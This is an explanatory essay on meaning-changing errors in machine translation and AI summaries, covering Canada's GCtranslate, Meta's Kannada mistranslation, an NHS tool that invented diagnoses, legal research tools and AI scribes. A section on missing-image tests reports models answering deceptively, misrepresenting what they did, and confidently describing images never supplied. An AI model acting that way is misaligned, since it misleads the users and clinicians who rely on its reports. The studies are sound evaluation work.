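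That argument is strongest for incoming messages, because a relief worker with a rough English version of a plea for help can ask a follow-up question. Publishing aid instructions is riskier, because a wrong deadline looks just like a right one and the reader may act on it. Where many residents can manage some English, a plain English notice with a phone number could well be safer than an unchecked translation. Having a fluent speaker correct a machine draft might save time, but if the draft is bad enough, translating from scratch would be quicker.

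Jimmie said she would have been happy to translate for FEMA but had more questions about working with Prisma. She expected AI to struggle with Yup'ik because a speaker has to understand the subject before building the word for it. Sally Samson, a Yup'ik professor of the language at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, doubted AI could master Yup'ik syntax and worried that even an accurate translation would lose the respect that Yup'ik speakers show one another in how they talk.

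Others are less wary. In the Juneau Empire's *Does AI have a place in Tlingit language revitalization*, a Lingít speaker named Twitchell laughed at a word in ChatGPT's Lingít that he had never seen, and doubted that another was a word at all. He still thought AI could give learners a starting point if it became accurate. Some Indigenous developers have built their own tools, including a chatbot that converses in Choctaw.

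Those developers decide how their tools use the language. Crystal Hill-Pennington, who teaches Native law at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, worries about outside companies that train AI on Indigenous translators' work, profit from it and stop dealing with the community. In a similar case that did not involve AI, the council of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe voted in 2022 to expel a nonprofit. Lakota elders had shared their knowledge with the group for years, and it had claimed copyright in what they shared and tried to sell textbooks of it to members of the tribe.

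Better translation requires more text, but communities want to control that text. Zamir and colleagues collected new paired Inuktitut and English text with the help of Nunavut's government. However, Up Here, a magazine about northern Canada, reported that northerners working in AI objected to a government handing its language data to large technology companies. One alternative is a closed system containing only material that speakers have verified and that outside companies cannot copy.

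Morgan Gray, a member of the Chickasaw Nation and a policy analyst at Arizona State University, says that a tribal nation needs full information about how an AI system would use its data, time to consider it, and the right to refuse. An agency that wants to use AI for these languages would have to ask the tribal nation for consent before a typhoon, because the week after one leaves little time to decide.

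## Fluent translations that change the meaning: Canada, California and Meta

Machine translation between English and French rarely produces gibberish like the Yup'ik that FEMA received, because developers have billions of words of both languages to train on. Its mistakes are more often fluent sentences with the wrong meaning, which even someone who reads French perfectly can miss without the English original.

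### How Canada built its own translator

Canada has two official languages, and its Translation Bureau, part of Public Services and Procurement Canada, translates for federal departments. Reevely and Hemmadi reported in *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (2025) that demand from departments and agencies fell 17% in the 2023–24 fiscal year, even though the government was producing more text. The bureau concluded that public servants were using free internet tools, which spread government data across servers, some of them outside Canada.

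The bureau responded by building GCtranslate, an AI tool that translates between English and French. According to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025), the bureau trained the tool on its own bilingual collection of 8 billion words. Such training usually adjusts the model to make a professional's translation of each sentence more probable. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), an announcement to staff, adds that the tool learned only from the bureau's content and uses the government's terminology. That should make its vocabulary better than a general tool's, but it probably also makes a mistranslated sentence read like any other official sentence.

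The training text may not match how people use the tool, though. In *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), a recorded talk from the Canada School of Public Service, Zepporah Toh, who directs AI and cloud services at the department, said employees were translating everyday texts that had never gone to the bureau. Those texts presumably include hurried messages full of shorthand, which are scarce among professionally translated documents.

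Toh also said that senior executives asked for the smallest version that employees could use, and that the team "did not have the time to actually go through all of those processes" normally required for a government technology project. She argued that the usual process would have taken two or three years, and that many of its documents might go unread anyway. She did not name the steps the team had skipped.

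Public Services and Procurement Canada launched GCtranslate for its own staff in June 2025 and extended it to five other organisations that September. The department announced a rollout across the whole public service, from 30 April 2026 to March 2027, in *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). Both of its news releases mention that translators assess the tool's quality, but neither gives an error rate.

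According to the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*, 69 organisations could use GCtranslate by 30 June 2026, and it had translated about 380 million words. The bureau's professionals handled about 253 million words in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026. The periods differ slightly, but within about a year of its launch the tool was translating more than the professionals.

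### What a 90% satisfaction rate measures

The Translation Bureau's *GCtranslate*, a set of slides for public servants, reports user satisfaction of over 90% during the first trial. The slides don't include the question the bureau asked or the number of people who answered.

Users had good reasons to be satisfied that had little to do with accuracy. Toh said employees had been waiting days or weeks for a translation, and the new tool was instant, secure and free of daily limits. An English speaker with weak French can judge those benefits but not whether the French is right.

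Let b be the share of users who can judge the translation, s the share of those users who are satisfied, and t the share of everyone else who is satisfied. Then

overall satisfaction = b × s + (1 − b) × t

Suppose everyone who cannot judge the translation is satisfied. An overall score of 90% then means that 80% of those who can judge it are satisfied if they make up half of the users, but only 50% if they make up a fifth. The half and the fifth are invented for illustration. Many Canadian public servants read both languages well, so the real position may be much better, but the published figure doesn't separate the two groups.

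It also leaves out two groups of people who might have complained. About 800 of the department's roughly 19,000 people used the tool each day during the first trial, and anyone who tried it once and disliked it may not have counted as a user by the time of the survey. The people who received the translations were not necessarily users either. About 70% of the tool's output is from English to French, so the person affected is typically a French-speaking colleague reading something that an English speaker wrote.

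A more useful survey would ask bilingual readers to compare a random sample of translations with their sources. The bureau employs hundreds of people who could do that, and its translators may well be doing it internally.

### Who reviews the French

The bureau tells users that they must carefully review machine translations, but the government has made review compulsory only for some of them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* says that departments should make GCtranslate their default AI tool for routine internal translation. It requires a professional translator to review anything high-impact, such as a text for the public or a minister. For everything else, the secretariat "strongly recommended" a review without specifying who should do it.

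The Translation Bureau's slides list laws, Cabinet submissions, contracts, health advisories and all public documents as texts in which an error could have serious consequences. They list informal emails, Teams messages, personal notes and minutes of internal meetings as suitable for AI. The bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* suggests asking whether an error could misinform someone, endanger their health or violate their language rights, and calling in a professional if so.

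This is a sensible way to ration reviewers, but the writer has to predict how much harm an error would do before knowing what the error is. Meeting minutes, for example, look routine, but a translation that turns "the committee did not approve the transfer" into "the committee approved the transfer" could send money to the wrong place.

The Translation Bureau is stricter about free internet tools. Its *Using new language technologies and machine translation* recommends them only where errors would have no consequences and either nobody will distribute the output or a professional will revise it first. An internal email would fail that test because it goes to other people. The looser rule for GCtranslate makes sense if it is much more accurate than the free tools, which is another reason to publish its error rate.

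Professionals can't realistically review everything, because they would have to check about one and a half times as many words as they translate in a year. Checking is usually faster than translating, but the bureau is also getting smaller. The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) reported that the bureau plans to cut 339 jobs over five years through retirements and resignations.

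The Canadian Association of Professional Employees (CAPE), the translators' union, told The Canadian Press that the result would be a "two-tier system". It said more than 90% of federal translation is from English to French, so French speakers bear the loss when quality falls. The bureau's figure for its professionals' work is 93%. Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, said AI could be useful but a qualified professional needed to be involved to avoid errors. *Nos droits linguistiques menacés par des machines* (2025), a letter from university professors of translation on CAPE's website, warned of hard-to-detect hallucinations and French tinged with English.

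The union has jobs to protect, and some of its claims are hard to reconcile with the figures. Antoine Hersberger, one of its vice-presidents, told Reevely and Hemmadi that clients who switch to AI usually return to human translators within a few months, after finding "massive mistakes or omissions". If most of them did, demand for the bureau's work would probably not have fallen so far, though clients who never find the mistakes have no reason to return.

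There is also a good case for the tool, because the alternative for many of these texts was Google Translate or no translation. About 30% of GCtranslate's output is from French to English, compared with 7% of the professional translators' work for departments, so the tool may be helping French speakers write in their own language at work.

### The errors reported in November 2026

MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (3 November 2026) reported "a ton of translating errors" in GCtranslate's first six months. Those months would cover only the trial if counted from the first launch, or run to the end of October if counted from the start of the wider rollout.

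A system that translates this much text can make many errors even if its error rate is low. At a hypothetical low rate of one meaning-changing error in every 10,000 words, GCtranslate's first 380 million words would contain 38,000 such errors. Judging the tool would require knowing how many words the checkers examined and how many of the errors changed the meaning.

Two of the examples in the coverage of Canada's translation plans predate GCtranslate. They come from a presentation the bureau prepared in December 2024, which Reevely and Hemmadi obtained through an access-to-information request. One is a sign, apparently at a security checkpoint, that tells people in English to put their keys, coins, pocket knives and smartphones in a bin, but in French to put them in "une poubelle", a garbage can. The other is a road sign telling cyclists to ride single file, which translates "file" as "fichier",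 the kind of file that holds documents.

The bureau now uses the bin and "poubelle" example to warn GCtranslate's users about errors in general. The ordinary English word "bin" can mean a tray or a garbage can, but French has separate words for them, so a translator has to work out which one the writer meant. A French-speaking traveller would probably see the tray and guess the meaning, but someone reading the same sentence in an email would not have that clue.

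National Magazine's *AI is not the panacea to translate court rulings* reported that the Supreme Court of Canada's registrar tested machine translation on several decisions and found errors and inconsistencies. The court could compare the translations with the originals before anyone relied on them.

### California's courts and the price of a wrong word

People who use a court in a language other than English are often at a disadvantage. Chang (2026), in *Automated Translation Errors in California Courts Raise Concerns*, reported that 35 legal and community groups had called for a halt to AI-generated court translations that no qualified person has reviewed. The article covered how translation errors affect Korean Americans' access to justice.

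The groups' demand allows machine drafts if someone qualified checks them, which could be harder to arrange in some courts than in others. Los Angeles and parts of Southern California account for 70.8% of the state's Korean-language interpretations, so a court elsewhere may have few people available who can read a Korean translation.

In July 2025 California's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, adopted a rule on generative AI. Courts that allow staff to use it must have a policy requiring staff to take reasonable steps to verify that the material is accurate. A clerk who reads English but not Korean can check an English summary, but would have to find a Korean reader to check a Korean notice. The rule also might not cover older translation software, because it applies only to generative AI.

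*The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on an interpreter's blog, describes two traffic stops in other states where a translation error affected the case. In September 2017 a Kansas trooper, Ryan Wolting, stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English. Wolting used Google Translate to ask for permission to search the car, and it produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?"

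"Buscar" means to look for something, while the usual verb for a police search is "registrar". Translated back into English with the same software, the question became "Can I find the car?" Cruz-Zamora agreed, and Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In June 2018 a federal court suppressed the evidence because Cruz-Zamora had not given clear, voluntary consent to a search.

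The question was in grammatical Spanish about a car, and the driver answered yes, so Wolting had no obvious reason to suspect the translation. The warning signs were much plainer in Pennsylvania in December 2018, when Trooper Jeremy Hoy and Vismani Canales Carmenates passed a phone back and forth. Google Translate left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned one answer into a sentence about "a bear for the girl" and a suitcase. Hoy carried on, although he had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle. The state's Superior Court upheld the suppression of the evidence in 2021.

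Google has greatly improved its software since then, so these cases are poor evidence of how often it would make such mistakes now, but they help show how the mistakes are discovered. Each driver faced criminal charges, and a court examined exactly what he had agreed to. A tenant who misses a hearing because of a mistranslated notice may have no lawyer, and the court's record would show only that the tenant did not appear.

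### Meta and the chief minister who had not died

A court chooses to translate a notice, but Meta platforms such as Facebook and Instagram can show a translation that neither the writer nor the reader requested.

The Indian film actress B. Saroja Devi died on 14 July 2025. Siddaramaiah, then chief minister of Karnataka, paid his respects, and his office posted about the visit in Kannada, the state's main language. Meta's automatic English translation began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday".

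Kannada word order suggests how this could have happened. English puts a description like "who died yesterday" after the person it describes, while Kannada puts it before. In English words but roughly Kannada order, the post ran:

Chief Minister Siddaramaiah / yesterday died / senior actress B. Saroja Devi's / body viewed / and last respects paid.

In the Kannada, "yesterday died" describes the actress, whose name follows it. A system that attaches the phrase to the name on its left reports the chief minister's death instead. Every word in the opening of the English sentence has a basis in the Kannada, and only the connection between them is wrong. The rest of the translation was clumsy and still had somebody paying "his last respects", which might have made a careful reader suspicious.

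On 17 July Siddaramaiah complained on X that faulty translation of Kannada on Meta's platforms was "distorting facts" and especially dangerous in official communications. His media adviser, K. V. Prabhakar, had written to Meta asking it to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it became reliable, and to work with experts in the language. Meta apologised and told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that it had fixed an issue that "briefly caused this inaccurate Kannada translation".

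Kannada has tens of millions of speakers, though far less digital text than French. Many people could have compared the two versions, but few had reason to. Siddaramaiah's staff wrote the post in Kannada and did not need the English translation, and most of the people who relied on it could not read the original. The error surfaced quickly because the translation said a famous man had died when he was alive. The same grammatical mistake in a post about two unknown people might have stayed up indefinitely.

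Facebook had made a more harmful mistake eight years earlier. According to rpstranslations, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer in October 2017, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours, and reportedly no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original caption. Facebook apologised then as well.

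### How a small change reverses a meaning

The errors fall into several kinds, and some are much easier to notice than others:

| Kind of error | What the source meant | What the translation conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong referent | The chief minister honoured an actress who had died | The chief minister had died |
| Wrong legal term | May I search the car? | May I look for the car? |
| Wrong everyday term | Put your keys in a tray | Put your keys in the garbage |
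| Omission | A driver's long answer to a police officer | Nothing |
| Addition | Good morning | Attack them |

The last row is an extreme case, since the software both dropped the greeting and added a threat. Medical terms can be mistranslated in the same way as legal ones. A doctor who writes "hold the blood thinner" wants the patient to stop taking it for now, but if the translation uses the everyday verb for keeping something, the patient could think they should keep taking it.

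Lost or misplaced negation is missing from the table because it needs a closer look. Here are two French sentences, written for illustration:

- "Vous ne pouvez déposer une plainte qu'après 30 jours." (You can file a complaint only after 30 days.)
- "Vous ne pouvez pas déposer une plainte après 30 jours." (You cannot file a complaint after 30 days.)

Under the first sentence, the reader must wait 30 days before complaining, while under the second, day 30 is the deadline. French forms "only" with "ne" and "que" and "not" with "ne" and "pas", so the sentences differ by one word in ten, counting "qu'" as a word. If the source means the first and the translation gives the second, a reader who waits as the law requires will believe it is too late to complain. A government office might publish either sentence.

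An automatic score can miss this kind of error too. Suppose a human translation has 20 different words, one of them "not" in the middle, and the machine's version is identical except that "not" is missing. On BLEU, the measure of overlap used to score the Inuktitut translations, all 19 of the machine's words match. So do 17 of its 18 two-word sequences, 15 of its 17 three-word sequences and 13 of its 16 four-word sequences. After a small penalty for length, the calculation is

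BLEU = 0.949 × (1 × 17/18 × 15/17 × 13/16)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

The sentence scores 86 out of 100, which is excellent, even though it means the opposite of its source. A clumsy but faithful paraphrase could easily score below 30.

Some damaging translations don't fit these categories. In February 2025, AI subtitles from NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, used the Chinese name Diaoyu for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The Chinese subtitles, which relied on Google Translate, referred to the right islands by the name Chinese speakers normally use, but they made a Japanese state-funded broadcaster appear to take China's side. NHK ended the service.

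### How often current systems do this

The error rate of machine translation depends on the language, the text and what the researchers count as an error. The choice of test sentences can affect the rate as much as the choice of model.

In October 2025, a team led by Alibaba researchers released HalloMTBench, a test of hallucination in translation from English into 11 languages. It divides hallucinations into two groups. In "instruction detachment", the model fails to do the job it was given, for instance by answering in the wrong language. In "source detachment", it produces content that the source does not support.

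To build the test, the team had four leading language models translate English texts. Other models flagged apparent hallucinations, which human experts then checked. The team kept 5,435 examples and tested 17 models on them. The test therefore consists of texts that at least one strong model had already mistranslated. This makes it useful for comparing models and finding what triggers their errors, such as unusually short or long sources, but it is a poor measure of how often a model hallucinates on ordinary text.

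As an invented example of how large the gap could be, suppose 1% of ordinary sentences are hard enough to enter a test like this, and a model hallucinates on 30% of them. If it translated every other sentence correctly, its everyday hallucination rate would be 0.3%, a hundredth of its rate on the test. The selection can also hide errors, because a translation that dropped a "not" would never have entered the collection if the judges missed the mistake.

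Ordinary documents give a better idea of everyday risk, though the best-known figures are old. In 2019, Elaine Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate on 100 sets of discharge instructions that an emergency department had given patients. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm.

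Those rates are per sentence, but a patient has to follow the whole document. The instructions averaged about six and a half sentences. If harmful errors occurred independently, about 12% of the Spanish documents and 42% of the Chinese ones would have contained at least one. Current systems are much better, but a system that makes a harmful error in only one sentence in a thousand would still make at least one in about 10% of 100-sentence documents.

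## London: a patient summary describing illnesses the patient did not have

In 2025, a man in London found an AI-generated summary in his medical record that described symptoms, diagnoses and medicines he had never had. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reconstructed the case from the man's records and an interview with him.

The man was healthy and in his mid-twenties, and he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His GP practice handled incoming documents with software from Anima Health. The company's AI tool, Annie, drafts a summary of a document and suggests codes for it, which are standard labels that let computers search medical records.

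Around the time of the hospital visit, an entry "generated by Annie AI" appeared in his record. It listed chest pain and shortness of breath, with "likely angina due to coronary artery disease" as the cause, and did not mention tonsillitis. It also listed a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes from late 2024 and several medicines with doses. The summary was supposedly based on a document from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, "Health City", with an invented postcode.

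The man later received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. Nolan presumed that the false summary had led to the invitation. That is plausible, because screening services in England use the diabetes codes in GP records to find people to invite, so nobody would have had to read the summary again.

He opened the letter late one evening and briefly worried that he had diabetes, then decided the letter was an administrative error. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse questioned the diagnosis. They looked through his history and found the AI-generated notes. He then requested his full record and traced the diagnosis to Annie's entry.

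The discovery owed a lot to luck. The false diabetes diagnosis led to a letter that made no sense to the patient, and he happened to see a nurse the next day. The false angina diagnosis might have stayed in the record until a doctor relied on it. Another NHS worker told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might never know anything was wrong. That is a serious gap if patients are often the ones who catch errors in AI-written notes, as a patient watchdog found, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

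### A reviewer who caught the mistake

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Nolan that a medical summariser on the staff had seen the mistake before it entered the record. The summariser started to correct the summary, got distracted, and "inadvertently saved the original version". Noble called it a "one-off case of human error" and said a person has to review every document before the practice files it or acts on it.

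If that account is right, the review nearly worked. Somebody looked at the summary and recognised that it was wrong, which can't have been very hard with an address in Health City. But the correction never reached the record. The earlier formula for errors that get through assumed that someone corrects every error a reviewer spots. Without that assumption, it needs another term, c, for the chance that a correction actually takes effect:

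N × e × (1 − r × d × c)

If staff review every summary and spot every error, r and d are both 1, and the formula becomes N × e × (1 − c). The number of false summaries in patients' records then depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often staff fail to correct an error they have spotted.

Suppose a practice handles 20,000 documents a year and loses one correction in 200. If 1% of the summaries need correcting, staff make 200 corrections and lose one. If 10% need correcting, they make 2,000 and lose ten, although they are just as careful as before. (All of these figures are invented.)

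This is why Noble and the other NHS worker can both be right. A person's slip put this summary into the record, but the worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The arithmetic supports that. Better training for the summariser would raise c a little, while a more accurate tool would reduce how often a slip matters.

Noble also gave no evidence for calling the error a "one-off". He did not say how often Annie's summaries needed correcting or whether anyone had looked for other lost corrections. If the software keeps a log of edits, the practice could search for summaries that a reviewer had changed but then saved in their original form.

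The software also made the result of a distraction harder to notice. Someone who gets distracted while writing a summary from scratch leaves a blank or half-finished entry, and a colleague can see that it needs attention. At this practice, the same lapse left a complete, tidy summary describing heart disease that the patient did not have.

### A low-risk device that depends on its reviewer

Anima had registered Annie with the UK's medicines regulator as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, which also covers bandages and examination lights. A manufacturer can generally declare for itself that a Class I device meets the rules, but an outside body must assess a Class IIa device.

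According to Nolan, a clinician must review the output of a Class I AI tool before anyone acts on it or enters it in a patient's record. The low-risk label therefore depends on that review, and Annie counts as an assistant because a clinician is supposed to check its summaries before anyone uses them.

It isn't clear that a clinician reviewed the summary. Noble spoke of "a human reviewer", and medical summarisers in general practice are usually administrative staff. An administrator can see that Health City is not a real place, but may not notice a wrong dose that looks plausible.

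Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that software takes on a medical purpose when it alters the original text rather than simply recording it. He said most such devices in common use were in Class I, and that at least one company, and probably many others, was rushing to start on Class IIa. A tool may belong in Class IIa if people rely on its output to make decisions about care. Anima was seeking Class IIa registration when Nolan wrote. An outside assessment might have examined how often Annie's summaries were wrong, though it could not have stopped a distracted person from saving the wrong version.

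### Possible causes of the false summary

Anima did not answer Nolan's questions, and nobody has published the technical cause. Several explanations fit the known facts.

Annie may have had no readable document to work from. If a scanned letter was blank or failed to load, a language model told to summarise it could have written a summary of a typical hospital letter instead. That would explain the missing tonsillitis and the generic address.

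The document may instead have contained placeholder text. Developers test software on made-up letters, and someone might type an address like "456 Care Road, Health City" into one. In that case, Annie's summary could have been faithful to a document that did not belong in a patient's record.

Alternatively, the content may have come from another document through a file mix-up. That would explain the detailed list of medicines, but not the imaginary hospital, unless the other document was itself an example.

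The original file and a log of what the software sent to the model would probably show where the false illnesses came from. Without them, other patients' records might help. Placeholder text would tend to appear in the same words in several records, while a model's inventions would vary. Another patient's details would match a real person, and the error would then also be a breach of privacy. The fix depends on the cause, since software that rejects blank files would still accept a sample letter.

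### Answers about images that nobody supplied

Experiments with missing images show that a missing document could lead to a summary like Annie's, although they can't show that it did.

OpenAI removed the charts from questions about charts in scientific papers and measured how often its models answered deceptively. The rate was 87% for an older model, o3, and 9% for gpt-5-thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents what the model did or how it reasoned, so the term does not necessarily imply intent to mislead. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with important content missing and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

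The improvement did not carry over to later models. Four months afterwards, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave these rates of deception:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Missing chart, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, looser output format | 34.1% | 54% |

The missing-chart test now counted any attempt to answer, so these rates may not be directly comparable with the earlier 9%. But the newer of these two models was clearly worse at handling a missing chart, though its overall deception rate had fallen by nearly four-fifths. An operator who looked only at the overall rate would have expected an improvement.

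OpenAI attributed part of the rise to strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave a model that obeys them no room to mention that the chart is missing. Strict instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose when the format was looser. A clinical summary template might create similar pressure, since it has spaces for the diagnosis and the medicines.

OpenAI's newer results are less specific. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in health conversations, GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at seeking more context when information might be missing. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of a later model, describes the model as asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, which would be the right response to an unreadable hospital letter. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model,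 explains that Anthropic also tests for "input hallucinations", which include content invented from missing inputs.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models from several companies 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, without any images. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". They counted a response only if it described the nonexistent image with no sign of doubt. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did so more than 60% of the time on average. With added instructions of a kind common in tests of these models, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

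The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, repeating each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most frequent single answers, but answers naming a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. Annie's angina and diabetes would fit that pattern, but they would also be natural choices for somebody writing a sample letter.

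A correct answer doesn't prove that a model used its input, either. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding with the images removed, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. A small text-only model, trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, relied on patterns in the questions to beat the leading models and outscore radiologists by more than 10% on average.

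When the researchers removed every question that any of three models could answer without the image, GPT-5.1's score on a microscopy test fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing on those five-option questions would score 20%. The lower score probably understates how well the model can interpret the images, because removing the questions it had answered without them also removed its lucky guesses.

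Asadi and colleagues suggested that a model might answer without using the image even when it has one, a hypothesis that *Mirage Probes* (2026) also discusses. They do not claim that models never use images. For a GP practice, the worry would be a tool that writes accurate summaries of typical letters partly because those letters are easy to predict. Its average accuracy would look good, but it would fail on unusual patients.

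*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for the behaviour and a partial fix. Ordinary training data for models that handle images contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never corrects a model for answering without the right image. The researchers therefore paired each question in turn with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of an unrelated kind, and trained a model to answer only when it had the right one.

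This training eliminated invented answers about blank images. The remaining ones came from wrong images of the same kind as the right ones, and the model also declined to answer some questions whose images were fine. If clinical documents work the same way, developers could fairly easily train a model to reject a blank scan, but another patient's letter would be much harder to reject because it looks just like the right one.

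Declining to answer can also lower a model's ranking, since most tests reward guessing. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, on accuracy because it answered 24% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined to answer the rest.

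### Real citations that do not support the claim

If Annie summarised a sample letter or another patient's document, the summary had a real source, but that source was not about the patient. Researchers have measured a similar problem in legal research software, which can link a false claim to a real court case.

These tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the user's question, so the model doesn't have to answer from memory. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate American legal research, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

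In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three AI legal research tools in the spring of 2024. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose them to suit the results, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly presented a source as supporting a statement. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one in six and gave incomplete answers to 62%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) notes that GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43%, so retrieval reduced hallucinations but left them common.

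Magesh and colleagues call a correct answer "misgrounded" if its citation does not support it. For example, an answer would be misgrounded if it correctly said that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning.

The tools also attached real citations to misleading or false claims. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the case in which the state's Supreme Court had struck that law down. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about loan collateral to the US Supreme Court, which had decided the opposite.

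The advertised promise was true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. They consider misused real cases potentially more dangerous than invented ones, which a lawyer can catch by searching a legal database. To catch a misused case, a lawyer has to read it, work out what the court decided, and check that no later court has overruled it.

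The researchers compared the answers with the documents each tool had retrieved to find what caused the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's, and some hallucinations had several causes. Westlaw's tool often found helpful documents and then misread them, so better search would have fixed only some of its mistakes.

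Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so these percentages are not everyday error rates. The percentages are also old, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the companies appear to have replaced the versions tested. In December 2025 OpenAI reported a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal and regulatory questions when the model could browse the web. That suggests a great deal of progress, but OpenAI's automated grader checked for factual errors, which don't include true statements with irrelevant citations.

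### Apple's news summaries

The London practice had a person reviewing Annie's summaries, but Apple had nobody checking the iPhone notification summaries written by Apple Intelligence. The week the feature arrived in the UK, in December 2024, it summarised a BBC News alert as "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself.

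The programmer Simon Willison noted that the feature had also reduced a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested". Both summaries were the right length and read like ordinary headlines. Willison believed that a small language model on the phone wrote them. If so, Apple's staff would not have seen a false headline before the reader did, and might never have seen it unless somebody sent them a screenshot.

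The BBC complained to Apple about the Mangione alert because the false headline appeared under the BBC's name, though the BBC had not written it and did not run the software. According to TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Falsely Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself*, a spokesperson said audiences had to be able to trust journalism published in the BBC's name, including notifications. After more false alerts in January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

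The BBC had a reputation to protect and enough influence to get Apple's attention. The London summary named a hospital that does not exist, so no hospital had a reason to complain, and the patient and a nurse were left to find the error.

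## Ontario and England: AI note-taking in the consulting room

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Unless someone keeps the recording, the only other account of the conversation is in the memories of the doctor and the patient. By contrast, Annie, the tool in the London case, summarised documents, so somebody could in principle go back to the original file.

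The doctor is still better placed to catch errors than FEMA's staff were with Yup'ik, because the doctor was in the room and understands the language of the note. In 2026, Ontario's auditor general and a patient watchdog in England each examined AI scribes and described notes that named the wrong drug.

### How a scribe turns a conversation into a note

A microphone records the consultation, speech recognition software transcribes the audio, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript. The clinician then corrects the draft and signs it. Errors can enter at every step.

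*Beyond human ears* points out that an AI scribe working only from audio cannot record body language or visible distress, which a human note-taker might record.

Speech recognition often struggles with drug names. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe working in Dutch that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a sentence meaning "patient reports no fun". Those mistakes are hard to miss, but others look normal. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), Toronto geriatrician Nihal Haque says his scribe once recorded a patient who had two drinks a week as abstaining from alcohol. He corrected the note, but a colleague reading it would have had no reason to suspect an error.

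*For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other fields, explains that a transcript only has to match the words, while a note requires judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested that judgement by putting the same 142 simulated or recorded consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, a clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and the note recorded the splint as applied, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026).

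Two of the three products also wrote up physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The patient's description of the rash still appeared in the note under physical examination, where a later reader would take it for the clinician's observation.

Notes also leave things out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which the same research group released alongside its audit, reports that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three earlier audits. A doctor may spot a wrong drug name when reading the note, but can notice a missing symptom only by remembering it.

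### The sentences that Whisper invented

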